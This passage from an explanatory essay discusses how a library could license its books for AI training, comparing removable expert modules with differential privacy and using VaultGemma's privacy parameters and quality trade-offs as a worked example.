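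Removing the news expert reduced performance on a news-writing task and had little effect on unrelated tasks, as intended. The seven specialized datasets, which included news, mathematics and code, were stand-ins for private collections, so the experiment shows that the method works technically, but not that libraries or publishers would join.

For a custodian, a removable expert is much more like a library book than a conventional model is. A library could train an expert on its scanned books, lend it for a year and have the developer remove it on the due date, without anyone having to guess which weights the books had affected.

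The developer could still keep a secret copy of the expert, or use the combined model's outputs to train another model before returning the expert. The expert may also have memorized passages, so the library would have to test it before lending it. HathiTrust's export rules would have kept such a file inside the capsule. Unlike a library that lends scans, a library that trains its own expert needs computing power and engineers.

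### Limiting what a model can learn from one passage

Differential privacy works during training, before there is anything to delete. Let D be a training set and D′ the same set with one record added or removed. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The smaller ε and δ are, the less difference any one record can make. If both were zero, no record would have any effect. Developers usually enforce the limit by capping how far each record can move the weights in one training step and then adding random noise.

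*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Google model with 1 billion weights, trained with differential privacy from the beginning. Google set ε at 2 and δ at about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Each record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or very roughly 800 words. Since e² is about 7.4, including one sequence in training can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most about 7.4, plus δ.

Cooper and colleagues' results give a sense of how strong this is. When they tested Llama on a book published after its training, the most likely 50-token passage had a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶. Suppose a private model would have the same chance of producing a passage it had never seen. Training on one sequence that contains the passage could raise this to at most

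7.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ + 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about 1 in 9 billion, far below the 1 in 1,000 that they count as memorization.

The guarantee weakens quickly when a passage appears more than once, because each sequence adds to the total effect. With nine copies, the same calculation gives a maximum probability of about 0.11%, just above the memorization threshold. This is a worst case, but famous passages appear on many websites, and models tend to memorize those passages. The guarantee is practically meaningless for a whole book. A 100,000-word novel fills about 127 sequences, so the probability could rise by a factor of up to e²⁵⁴, a number with more than 100 digits. To protect whole books, a custodian would have to ask the developer to treat each book as a single record, which would require far more noise.

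Even VaultGemma's protection greatly reduces the model's quality. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it answered about 11% of questions correctly, compared with about 40% for Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of similar size without this protection. Some of the gap may come from other differences in the two models' training. Google says VaultGemma is about as useful overall as ordinary models from five years earlier. Private training may also make a model more likely to invent facts, a problem that *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) examines.

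A custodian might accept this drawback for medical records, where the main concern is that a model could reveal one patient's details. Differential privacy is less useful for a library's books, because the developer would still keep whatever the model learned from the collection as a whole, such as how novelists build a plot, and could use it to compete with the authors. The library also could not withdraw that benefit on the due date, since differential privacy limits each passage's influence without recording where in the model that influence ended up.
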